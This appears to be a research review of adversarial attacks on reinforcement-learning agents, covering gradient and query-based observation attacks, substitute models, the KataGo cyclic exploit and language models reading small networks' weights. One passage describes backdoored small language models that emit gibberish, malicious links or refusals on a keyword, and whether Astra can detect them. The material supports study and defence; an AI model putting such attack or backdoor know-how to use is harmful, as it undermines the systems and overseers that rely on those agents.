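Gradients seem to matter more once a developer has made the victim less sensitive to small changes in its observations. Sun and colleagues attacked four robots trained with SA-PPO, an earlier method that penalises a policy for changing its actions when its observation changes slightly. PA-AD, which uses gradients, did more damage to all four than Zhang and colleagues' gradient-free attack. PA-AD reduced Ant's score to −1,296 and Walker's to 1,042, while the gradient-free attack left them with 2,511 and 2,908.

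Sun and colleagues' results for robots trained against a learned attacker are harder to interpret. A Walker trained against Zhang and colleagues' kind of attack, which doesn't use the victim's gradients, still scored 3,663 under that attack but only 1,224 under PA-AD. Some of that gap surely comes from the Walker facing an unfamiliar attack, rather than from PA-AD's use of gradients. By contrast, a Hopper that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD and only 1,529 under the attack without gradients. The SA-PPO results are easier to interpret because those robots had trained against neither attack.

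### Gradients from another network

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison for an attacker who has no contact with the victim. It introduces an attack called AAT, which chooses each change based on the frames and changes that came before it. AAT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It is trained on 40,000 recorded games in which older attacks, most of them based on gradients, interfered with a policy, and the training gives more weight to the changes that did the most lasting damage.

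He and colleagues ran each attack twice against the same victims. In the white-box test, the attacker had the victim's weights. In what they call the black-box test, the attacker developed the whole attack on substitute models with different training algorithms and network designs, then used it on the victim. The attacker didn't query the victim or train a substitute to imitate it. The table shows average scores for DQN victims over ten runs.

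| Attack | Breakout, weights | Breakout, substitute | Pong, weights | Pong, substitute | Chopper Command, weights | Chopper Command, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 20 | 20 | 3,556 | 3,556 |
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | −20 | 18 | 401 | 2,015 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | −21 | −10 | 789 | 894 |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | −21 | −18 | 409 | 569 |

FGSM weakened the most without the victim's weights. In Pong, it made the victim lose nearly every point with the weights but had almost no effect without them. In Chopper Command, it removed 89% of the score with the weights and 43% with a substitute. AAT weakened much less. It removed 98% of the score in Breakout with the weights and 92% without them, and 89% and 84% in Chopper Command. PA-AD weakened little in Chopper Command, but in Pong its effect shrank by about a quarter of the available score range, which runs from 21 to −21.

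Huang and colleagues found that FGSM transferred fairly well in most games. Their results may differ from those of He and colleagues because Huang's networks all shared one design, while He and colleagues deliberately used different designs.

This table may understate the advantage of having the weights. In Pong, PA-AD did better with a substitute than with the weights against the victims trained with TRPO (−14 versus −10) and PPO (−16 versus −10). An attacker with the weights can always ignore them and use a substitute, so the white-box version can't have been the best attack available in those tests.

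The paper's results for three other games also have a problem. In Qbert, the white-box and black-box averages are identical to two decimal places for every attack and victim. The same is true of all but one average in Space Invaders, and of every victim except DQN in Seaquest. This is probably a copying error. Taken at face value, the tables for these games would imply that an attacker does just as well without the weights, so it is safer to leave the tables out.

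AAT produces each change in a single pass through its own network, which takes about 2 milliseconds and doesn't need the victim's gradients. But it did need good examples to learn from. In Seaquest, when trained on recordings of successful FGSM attacks, which use gradients, it lowered a DQN victim's score from 2,385 to 360. When trained on recordings of random interference, it lowered the score only to 2,326. Gradients can therefore be very useful for training an attack, even if the attack doesn't compute them when it runs.

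In the football simulator that Casper and colleagues also used, He and colleagues saw that attacks such as FGSM often made the player with the ball lose control of it. AAT, which accounts for longer-term effects, tended to make him pass to an opponent.

### An agent with a memory

Many newer agents choose actions using earlier frames as well as the current ones. DreamerV3, a widely used example, learns a model of its environment and keeps an internal summary of everything it has seen. Noise in a single frame changes this summary only slightly, and later frames can correct it.

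In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Go researchers, attacked DreamerV3 through its critic, the part of the network that estimates value. They ran the victim and, for each of 600 frames, used gradients to find a change that lowered the critic's estimate. Each change consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, but the 600 changes were very similar. They extracted the 32 patterns that best summarise these changes. During the attack, they used gradients only to decide how much of each pattern to add. They also carried over three quarters of the previous frame's mixture, which reduced flicker and so made the change harder to notice.

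On a walking task, this reduced the average score from 952 to 704, or 26%. In Pong the average fell from 21 to 3, and in the survival game Crafter from 10.1 to 7.1. These results deserve some caution because each average comes from five episodes, and every Pong average is a whole number, which would be unlikely for averages of five games.

The experiments in which they removed one part of the method at a time are more informative. All of these are for the walking task:

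| Version of the attack | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Full method | 26.1% |
| Without smoothing over time | 26.8% |
| All 12,288 pixel values, frame by frame | 12.6% |
| 32 random patterns | 6.9% |
| Gradient of predicted reward instead of value | 4.8% |

All five versions had the victim's weights and could change each pixel value by up to 24/255, or 0.094. This is about 470 times the change that PA-AD needed to make a DQN victim lose every point in Pong. Yet the plain frame-by-frame attack removed only an eighth of the walker's score. Gradients alone were not enough, and those taken from the wrong output were nearly useless. The best version also requires the critic, which some finished agents lack.

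A single fixed pattern, added to every frame, did almost as well as the full method on the walking task (23%) and equally well in Crafter, but it barely affected the Pong score. An attacker could use the weights once to compute such a pattern and then apply it without further access.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues present all of their comparisons as white-box, though one may not be. They list PA-AD among the older attacks but describe it as a network that learns from the victim's reward to output pixel changes directly, with no director and no gradients. That is much closer to Zhang and colleagues' method. It reduced the walker's score by 17% and left the Pong victim with 17 points. If the description matches what they ran, gradients again helped, modestly in walking and a lot in Pong. They don't report how long this attacker trained, so it may just have needed more time.

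Query access could in principle replace the gradients here too, though nobody has tested this. Once the attacker has the 32 patterns, estimating a gradient takes 33 queries instead of 12,289. But finding the patterns took 8 gradient steps for each of 600 frames, which would come to about 59 million queries if the attacker changed one input at a time. A local copy answering 1,000 queries per second could do this in about 16 hours. The copy would also have to return its value estimate, and the attacker would have to be able to restore its memory before each query.

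### Adding stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan and colleagues attacked the Go program KataGo by adding two moves to a position before it replied. This is the closest thing in Go to adding noise to a frame, but each point on the board is empty, black or white, so no change can be as small as a quarter of a grey level.

An attacker who can test every possible change to the board has little reason to use gradients. On a board with 250 empty points, there are 250 × 249 = 62,250 ways to add one black and one white stone, and an attacker with query access can run the network on all of them. If the victim searches 100 positions before each move, trying every pair takes about 6 million evaluations, which is still feasible on a local copy.

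The attacker must also work out whether KataGo's reply is a mistake. KataGo's gradients are little help, because they come from the network whose evaluation is in doubt. A deeper search or a second engine would be more useful, and neither requires access to KataGo's weights.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues consider the attack unrealistic, an objection that applies at least as strongly to changing pixel values by 0.0002.

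### From altered observations to legal moves

An opponent limited to legal moves can use gradients to find an observation that would mislead the victim, but gradients don't provide a way to bring that observation about. The faint changes that work so well in Atari would usually be impossible to produce by playing, since a Pong player, for example, can't make thousands of pixels slightly brighter by moving a paddle.

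PA-AD beat the attacker without gradients so clearly in Atari because gradients let it choose among 18 actions instead of learning 28,224 outputs. This reduction was the main advantage of gradients in these experiments, but an opponent that attacks through its own moves hardly needs it. Such an opponent already has only 19 actions to choose from in the football simulator and at most 362 in Go. PA-AD's director also chooses from a small set of actions, and it learns by ordinary reinforcement learning without using the victim's gradients.

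The results could also understate how much the weights would help an attacker in Go. An attacker who alters observations can interfere at every step and soon sees the effect on the victim's reward, but a Go opponent may have to prepare a trap over a hundred moves and learns only at the end whether it worked. If the weights contained some early sign that a trap was succeeding, they could help more in Go than in any of these experiments, where feedback was plentiful.

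Gleave and colleagues' simulated robots would allow a more direct test. A researcher could use gradients to find misleading poses, train an opponent to adopt them, and measure how many fewer games it needs than an opponent trained only through play.

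## Can a substitute model replace access to the victim?

An attacker who can't get the victim's weights can train a network to imitate the victim, or develop the attack on a similar program whose weights are public. In one simulated robot contest, an attack that used an imitation did about as well as the same attack using the victim's real network. In Go, the adversary trained against KataGo lost nearly all its games against other programs, but a human expert who had studied the adversary's games won six of nine games against one of those programs.

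### Learning to imitate a policy

Suppose the attacker has recorded $N$ decisions, each consisting of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the victim took there. The simplest way to train an imitation $\hat\pi_\theta$ is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

An attacker with query access can also read the probabilities of the actions that the victim didn't take. The loss for a state $s$ then becomes

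$$-\sum_a \pi_\nu(a \mid s) \log \hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = H(s) + \sum_a \pi_\nu(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\nu(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

$H(s)$ depends only on the victim, so training can't change it. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are the same. Averaged over enough visits to the same state, the recorded actions give the same loss as the full probabilities, so training on either leads to the same imitation. Training on the probabilities takes far fewer visits, although the difference is small if the victim almost always plays the same move in a given state.

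The substitute's training loss covers only the recorded states. Suppose one in a thousand recorded Go positions contains a ring of stones in danger of capture. A substitute that mispredicts KataGo's move only in these positions is 99.9% accurate but useless for planning a cyclic attack, because it might save a ring that KataGo would abandon. The attacker can keep recording games while the attack develops, so that the data includes the unusual positions it creates.

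Long traps also require a more accurate imitation than short ones do. If an imitation predicts each reply correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets eight replies in a row right only 66% of the time.

A gradient-based attack needs the imitation to match the victim's slopes as well as its outputs. Suppose the victim's output is $x$ and the imitation's is $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The two never differ by more than 0.01, but the victim's slope is always 1, while the imitation's varies between −9 and 11. Real networks are usually smoother than this, but a close match in behaviour still doesn't guarantee useful gradients.

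### Copying the victim's action values

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an imitation to attack what the victim observes. In two Atari games and the driving simulator TORCS, their victims were DQN networks. The attacker collects a set of frames $s_i$ with the victim's list of action values $q_i$ for each, and trains the substitute to minimise

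$$\sum_i \sum_a p_i(a) \ln \frac{p_i(a)}{\hat\pi_\theta(a \mid s_i)}, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q_i / \tau)$$

The softmax function turns the values into probabilities, and a lower temperature $\tau$ puts more probability on the highest-valued action. The attacker then uses FGSM on the substitute to compute a change to each frame, and shows the altered frame to the victim.

This attack needs query access that returns a value for every action, so someone who sees only the victim's moves couldn't train the substitute this way. The attack also has no play-only baseline, because the attacker changes frames instead of playing against the victim.

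Xiao and colleagues compared an attack that used an imitation of the victim with FGSM on a network trained separately for the same task. On TORCS, the imitation led to a more damaging attack, even when its network had a different design from the victim's. The paper shows the difference only in graphs, but it suggests that imitating a particular victim helps an attacker more than learning the same task does.

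An attacker with query access can also estimate the gradients without training a substitute. The standard method tests each pixel slightly brighter and slightly darker, which takes 14,112 queries for a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels. Xiao and colleagues reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,100 by testing random pixels first, then only the neighbours of pixels with large gradients. The attack remained about as effective.

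Even so, they consider this too slow to use while the victim is playing. With a substitute, the attacker makes all the queries before the attack. Another solution is to estimate the gradients for some early frames, average them into one pattern and add it to every later frame. On TORCS, this worked almost as well as the same attack with exact gradients.

### A substitute for gradients inside the game

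Gradients might also help an opponent that is limited to legal moves, by identifying when its behaviour has the most effect on the victim. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in You Shall Not Pass and a simulated version of Pong. (This Wu is not the author of KataGo.) Their attack repeats these steps:

1. The adversary plays against the victim, and the attacker records the victim's observations and actions.
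2. One network, $F$, learns to predict the victim's action from its observation. Another learns to predict the victim's next observation.
3. The attacker uses the gradients of $F$ to estimate how much the victim's action currently depends on the part of its observation that shows the adversary.
4. PPO trains the adversary to win, with an extra reward for changing the victim's action while changing its observation as little as possible. The extra reward counts for more when the estimate in step 3 is high.

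Robots' actions are lists of numbers, so the imitation loss measures distances instead of probabilities:

$$\sum_j \max\big(|F(o)_j - a_j| - \epsilon_a,\; 0\big)^2$$

Here $o$ is the victim's observation, $a_j$ is the $j$th number in its action, and errors smaller than $\epsilon_a$ don't count.

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the victim's observations and actions, but not its network. They argue that this is realistic because both players share an environment. That seems right for Pong, where the action is a paddle movement, but in You Shall Not Pass an attacker would have to infer the commands to the runner's joints from how the runner moves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would be harder without this information. The attack therefore needs somewhat more than play-only access.

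The table shows the approximate average win rates in You Shall Not Pass after 20 million training steps.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain play-only training | 50% |
| Extra reward with a constant weight | 50% |
| Extra reward with random weights | 40% |
| Extra reward weighted by the imitation's gradients | 60% |
| The same, with the victim's real network | 60% |

The plain method comes from Gleave and colleagues, who reported 86% for the best of five adversaries. Wu and colleagues got a lower figure, which they believe is because they averaged over eight training runs. Jiang and colleagues got 51% in their rerun, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' result.

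In Pong, the attack won nearly 100% of games, compared with about 90% for plain training. It also took fewer steps to reach a 50% win rate, needing 1 million instead of 1.3 million in Pong and 11 million instead of 20 million in You Shall Not Pass.

The version with a constant weight used the same two imitation networks but gave no improvement, so the gain came from timing the disturbance to the victim. That timing depends on gradients, and the imitation's gradients were good enough, since replacing the imitation with the victim's real network made almost no difference in either game.

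This is one of the few direct tests of what the weights add to an attack through legal moves when the method and amount of training are held fixed. The Pong result provides little evidence about final win rates, because an attack that already wins nearly every game can't improve much. The You Shall Not Pass result is more informative because the attack had plenty of room to improve.

However, Wu and colleagues used the real network only in place of $F$. They didn't give the adversary the victim's activations, which helped in football, or try any other attack that the weights would allow. Their result shows that an imitation can replace the weights in this attack, but a different white-box attack might still do better.

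### Predicting the victim's next action

In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) gave the adversary a forecast of the victim's next action. At each step, an imitator predicts the action $\tilde a_\nu$ from the victim's current state, and the adversary's policy, $\pi_\phi(a \mid s, \tilde a_\nu)$, takes that prediction as an extra input. Casper and colleagues' football adversary similarly received the victim's action probabilities before it moved, but from the victim itself rather than a copy.

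The imitator learns through a method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that a pair of state and action came from the real victim. The imitator tries to make its own pairs pass as the victim's. Leaving out a term that controls how varied the imitator's actions are, the objective is

$$\max_{\hat\pi} \min_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\nu}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big]$$

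Bui and colleagues also tried an enhanced imitator, which gets an extra reward when the adversary does badly, so it learns to play like a stronger version of the victim. They did this to compensate for the shortage of recorded games early in training.

The attacker needs the victim's states and actions but not its probabilities, weights or answers to queries. Like Wu and colleagues' attack, this one may require more information than an ordinary opponent can see.

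Bui and colleagues built their attack on the one in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021). That earlier attack rewards the adversary for reducing the victim's reward as well as increasing its own. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games that each adversary won.

| Game | Plain play-only training | Guo and colleagues | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
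|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Humanoid Sumo | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Ant Sumo | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The enhanced imitator beat plain training by 41 percentage points in Kick and Defend, 11 in You Shall Not Pass and 50 in humanoid Sumo. Much of this came from the changed reward, since the differences from Guo and colleagues' attack were 9, −1 and 36 points. Imitation therefore made a large difference only in humanoid Sumo. In ant Sumo, all the attacks won less often than the ordinary opponent, which won 39% of games. The three stronger attacks mostly learned to draw, and won or drew about 80% of games.

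Each adversary played 1,000 games, which is enough to estimate its win rate precisely, but retraining it could change that rate by much more than the smaller differences in the table.

A more accurate imitation isn't necessarily better for the attacker. The enhanced imitator is designed to depart from the victim's behaviour, yet attacks that used it did better than attacks that used the ordinary imitator in *Kick and Defend* and *You Shall Not Pass*. Training against a slightly stronger imitator may have kept the adversary from relying on mistakes that the real victim seldom made.

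To find out how much the adversaries used the forecast, Bui and colleagues hid the victim's body from the adversary but not from the imitator. In humanoid Sumo, the adversary with the ordinary imitator still won 69% of games, down from 73%, while Guo and colleagues' adversary dropped from 36% to 1%. The forecast clearly helped the adversary, but it also carries information about the victim's position and movement, because the imitator predicts the action from them. The experiment can't separate the benefit of that information from the benefit of knowing the victim's policy.

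Casper's results with a learned model of a football victim may be weaker because football observations are far larger than a simulated robot's, which could make the victim harder to imitate. Differences in method could also explain the weaker results.

### Taking the cyclic attack to other Go programs

An attacker can also develop the attack on a public program, rather than on an imitation of the victim, and then try it on another program. Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic adversary against KataGo and tested it, without further training, on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs in the style of AlphaZero. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, but 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

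Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the same team, did far better. According to the project's page *Human games*, he studied the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games (93%) against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot available there at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

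He also won a game after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would let a top human player beat practically anyone. Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games, and he also won a game against it with 100,000 visits. Nine games are too few to give a precise win rate, but luck can't explain why he did so much better than the adversary. A player with the adversary's 6.1% chance of winning each game would win six or more out of nine only about four times in a million.

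Leela Zero therefore has a similar weakness, and KataGo was a good enough substitute for finding it. The problem was carrying out the attack, because even against Leela Zero, the adversary's search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's network. Suppose KataGo would ignore a threat 95% of the time but Leela Zero only 40%. The adversary would still plan for the 95% case, and could waste moves on a trap that Leela Zero was about to escape.

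Pelrine needed only the general plan of the attack and could adjust to the program's replies. He was also a much better Go player than the adversary, so his results reflect his own skill as well as the strategy he learned from the records.

Inaccurate predictions may not be the only reason the adversary transferred so badly. Tony Wang, another member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it in both of his games, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary's search had modelled him as KataGo, but the team expects it would have lost even with an accurate model of him, because it also transferred poorly to other versions of KataGo. Its network was trained on games against one victim, so its estimates of which positions are promising may also be wrong against others.

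Putting Leela Zero's network into the adversary's search, without retraining the adversary, would separate the two explanations. If the adversary then won many more games, the predictions were the main problem. The test would require query access to Leela Zero, so it would not measure pure transfer.

### When a substitute is good enough

In the attacks of Wu and colleagues and of Bui and colleagues, the adversary kept playing against the real victim throughout training. If the imitation gave bad guidance, the adversary lost games and PPO corrected its policy. The recordings also included the unusual states that the adversary created. The Go adversary had no such correction against Leela Zero. Training against the real victim probably matters more than whether the substitute is an imitation or a public program.

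An imitation is less useful to an attacker when the victim is hosted and the number of games is limited. Wu and colleagues' attack still took 11 million steps against the real victim to win half its games. To need fewer, the attacker would have to train mostly against the imitation, and the attack could then come to rely on the imitation's errors.

One robot experiment suggests that transfer also depends on the attack's objective. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks with and without the victim's gradients on a small physical robot. Without the gradients, a standard attack lost about two thirds of its effect, while an attack on an objective learned from recordings of safe behaviour lost only about a quarter. With so few runs, the smaller drop could be due to chance.

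The standard attack is designed to change the controller's action as much as possible, so it depends on how one particular network responds to small changes. The other attack targets states that any safe controller would avoid, so it should depend less on the victim's network. In simulation, recordings of a different controller performing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim, which fits this explanation.

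For self-driving vehicles, Sun, Abdo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, report high success rates against two driving systems and attribute this to strong transfer. However, these success rates don't show how much of an attack's strength remains when it is moved from one system to another. Measuring that requires comparing the transferred attack with one developed directly on the second system, as Fan and colleagues did for their robot.

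A private Go program would be harder to attack through a substitute model than the robots, because the attacker needs accurate predictions over many moves. Wang and colleagues' adversary played 2,300 games a month on a public server. At that rate, an attacker could record roughly 230,000 of the victim's moves a month, assuming about 100 per game. Recording ten million moves would take more than three and a half years, and Wang and colleagues expect that imitating a Go program from scratch would require even more moves.

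The attacker could probably use fewer recorded games by starting from KataGo's public network and training it further on the private program's moves. The copy would already play strong Go and would only have to learn how the private program differs. Whether it would also learn how that program treats rings depends on how many positions with rings the recorded games contain. The attacker could produce more of these positions by using Pelrine's strategy.

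## Can a weakness be read from the weights themselves?

An attacker who has the victim's weights could study the network for weaknesses before playing any games. No published study appears to have produced a working exploit this way. Researchers have found traces of the cyclic weakness inside KataGo, but only after an adversary had exposed it. Language models have worked out the complete strategy of some very small networks from their weights alone.

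### Traces of the ring inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues made three pairs of Go positions that differed by only one or two stones. In one position of each pair, a group of stones formed a complete ring, and in the other the ring had a gap. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect which groups were safe or which move was best. But in two of the three pairs, many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently.

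They then compared the network's internal activations in the two positions. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per board point. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, although only a stone or two had changed. Earlier layers showed no similar pattern. The same channels stood out when they compared KataGo with a later version trained on positions with rings. As a check, they made an equally small change in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

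These channels are therefore probably involved in the misjudgement, but they may not cause it. The original and retrained networks begin to differ sharply around layer 21, so layer 26 may just be where the error is easiest to see.

The comparison is less useful for discovering an exploit, because the researchers had to know that rings mattered before they could make the pairs. Wang and colleagues say they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary. An attacker who already suspected rings could have compared KataGo's win estimates for each pair, which takes only query access. Without that suspicion, the attacker would have to search some 40 layers of activations without knowing which positions to compare.

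### Naming a game from its player's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post about language models that read another network's weights as text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised a network that played Pong, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Kundu's *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra named the right game for all four game-playing networks in the post, without a list of games to choose from.

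Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, both models did no better than chance, so they hadn't been guessing from the size of the network.

Most of what the models read came from the input layer, which contains about 16,000 of each network's roughly 17,000 weights. Every input represents one kind of object in one cell of a 10 × 10 board. During training, the adjustment to the weight $W_{ij}$ from input $i$ to unit $j$ is proportional to

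$$x_i\,\delta_j$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $\delta_j$ measures how much the error depends on unit $j$. If an object never appears in a cell, $x_i$ is always zero and the weights keep their small starting values. The overall size of an input's weights, $\sqrt{\sum_j W_{ij}^2}$, therefore shows where objects appeared during training. Goworek and colleagues plotted these sizes as heatmaps, on which a person can see the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man.

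They also trained networks on three games that weren't in the original test. Astra recovered the layout of each board but missed most of the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but inferred that the agent collected moles by stepping on them. The agent hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. In a falling-asteroid game, Astra never identified the spaceship below as the source of the bullets. In a shooting game, it identified "up" and "down" as the actions that fired shots in only one of three attempts.

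One of these readings comes close to finding a weakness. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for much less time, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. If an opponent could decide where the moles appeared, it could put them in the other three, though it could also have learned which holes the network used by watching a few games.

### Familiar answers and hidden faults

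Kundu made the layout harder to read by training Atari policies on the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a picture. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts on four networks of 13,586 weights each. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. However, there are published lists of what each byte means in each game, and Kundu found that these mattered. In 47 of 56 runs on policies for simple control tasks, Claude named the familiar benchmark with the same number of inputs and outputs as the network, which suggests that it often relied on the network's shape.

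*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar problem with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the dataset as CIFAR-10, a common set of pictures of animals and vehicles, but it gave the same answer, with less confidence, after Ahmed shuffled the weights. When Ahmed reordered the outputs instead, Claude still found which four belonged together but named them as if they were in the usual order. Ahmed concludes that Claude did accurate local arithmetic on the weights and filled in the meaning from its knowledge of public datasets.

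Relying on familiar answers seriously limits an attacker. Knowing that a network plays Go doesn't help an attacker beat KataGo, and the language model's training data won't include a weakness that nobody has discovered yet.

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether language models could find a hidden fault. They trained a small language model to write gibberish whenever it saw a particular keyword. Astra was given the weights of this model and a clean one but could not run either. It picked out the faulty model in 10 of 10 attempts. When the researchers had instead added the fault through a little extra training at the end, Astra succeeded in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword in either test.

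In a harder test, one of two small sets of added weights made a language model insert malicious links or refuse to help when it saw a keyword. Astra did no better than chance at picking the harmful set, and in 64 attempts it never identified the keyword or its effect. An attacker would need to know the keyword to use the fault, just as an attacker in a game needs to know which moves cause the victim's mistake.

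### Recovering a complete strategy

Language models have done much better with tiny networks that follow exact rules. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) used networks that play repeated two-action games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player does best in a single round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

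The networks are recurrent, which means that they carry numbers over from one round to the next as a memory:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad a_t = \arg\max\,(W_o h_t + c)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the opponent's last action and a marker for the first round, $h_t$ is a memory of 32 numbers, and $a_t$ is the network's action. The three matrices have 96, 1,024 and 64 weights, and the constants $b$ and $c$ add another 34, for a total of 1,218.

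A single memory unit is enough to show how the weights can determine a strategy. Let $d_t$ be 1 if the opponent defected in the last round and 0 otherwise. Suppose that

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_t + w\,h_{t-1})$$

and the network defects whenever $h_t$ is greater than 0.5. If $w = 0$, the network copies the opponent's last action, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. If $w = 1$, one defection keeps $h_t$ at 1 or more forever, so the network never cooperates again. This strategy is called grim. If $w = 0.6$, the network punishes a single defection for two rounds. Anyone who can see $w$ knows how long the network holds a grudge. A trained network may spread the same rule over many units, so finding it takes more work.

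Crayton gave the network's weights to a mid-size language model from DeepSeek and asked it to write down the network's state machine, which lists the states, the action the network takes in each, and the state it moves to after each opponent action. The model answered in a single reply without tools. Crayton then compared the answer with the real network on every sequence of up to ten opponent actions.

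The model recovered the strategy in 62 of 66 replies. It succeeded in 44 of 48 replies for networks that Crayton had built directly from a machine, half of them rearranged to hide their structure. It succeeded in all 18 replies for networks trained to imitate a machine. For tit-for-tat, it returned exactly the right machine. In its worst answer, the model gave a machine with 36 states for a network that needed only two.

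In a separate test, the model predicted the network's action after each of 15 short histories. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies, including all six about networks with shuffled weights. Shuffling destroys the strategy a network has learned, but the network still responds to its inputs in some way. The correct predictions are strong evidence that the model was calculating the network's behaviour, at least for networks of this size.

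Goworek and colleagues report a similar success with a larger network. Astra had written a Breakout player with 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated it into Python programs that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both could analyse the weights with code but couldn't run the network. They also noticed that the network ignored the bricks. It was unusually easy to read because Astra had planned it like a computer program, whereas ordinary training uses nearly all of a network's weights.

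### From the strategy to a best response

Once the attacker knows the state machine, finding the best response takes a short calculation. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9, as in Crayton's experiments.

Tit-for-tat has two states, one in which it will cooperate next and one in which it will defect. Let $V_C$ and $V_D$ be the most points the attacker can expect from each state onwards. In each equation, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect:

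$$V_C = \max(3 + 0.9V_C,\; 5 + 0.9V_D)$$

$$V_D = \max(0 + 0.9V_C,\; 1 + 0.9V_D)$$

The solution is $V_C = 30$ and $V_D = 27$. Defecting against a cooperating tit-for-tat player brings 5 points now but leads to the worse state, for a total of 29.3, which is less than the 30 from cooperating. The best response is therefore always to cooperate, so the attacker can't exploit the machine even with full knowledge of it.

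Other machines are easier to exploit. Pavlov, which also has two states, keeps its current action if the opponent cooperates and switches if the opponent defects. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. The table shows the attacker's expected points from three simple plans. For each victim, at least one of these plans is a best response.

| Victim | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
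|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| Grim | 30 | 14 | 9.3 |
| Pavlov | 30 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 17.6 | 40.5 |

An attacker who always cooperates can't tell these four victims apart, because they all cooperate in return. To learn more by playing, the attacker has to defect, and a single defection against grim cuts the attacker's expected total from 30 to at most 14. If there is only one match, reading the weights beforehand could be worth 16 points.

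An attacker with query access can avoid that loss too, by testing a copy of the network. In Crayton's experiments, a simple search that was given the number of states recovered six of eight machines with 64 queries and all eight with 256. Crayton notes that better query methods exist. For networks this small, reading the weights therefore saves the attacker a few hundred queries at most.

Crayton tested reading a network and exploiting an opponent as separate tasks, not in sequence. In the second task, the model received the payoffs and an English description of the possible opponents, and wrote an optimal strategy as a state machine in all 20 replies. Combining the two tasks would probably work for these networks, since an ordinary program can also calculate the best response once the network's state machine is known.

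The same model was much worse at finding mistakes. Crayton changed a good network's action in one state, then asked the model for the first round in which the network would go wrong and a correction. The model found the round in 5 of 18 replies and repaired the network in 4. Takehi and colleagues had reported a perfect repair of a simulated car, but Crayton points out that Astra also received the car's score and a recording of it failing. An attacker looking for an unknown weakness has no such recording.

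### The distance to a Go program

KataGo's 40-block network has roughly 47 million weights, if each block contains the usual two layers of 3 × 3 filters. That is nearly 39,000 times as many as in Crayton's networks. Kundu measured 2.6 tokens per weight for a compact format. At that rate, printing KataGo's weights would take more than 120 million tokens, so a language model would have to analyse them with code.

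The heatmaps that made the small game networks easy to read wouldn't work for KataGo either. Its filters apply the same weights at every point on the board, so no point has weights of its own to plot. A ring also involves many points, and the input layer may have nothing that corresponds to it.

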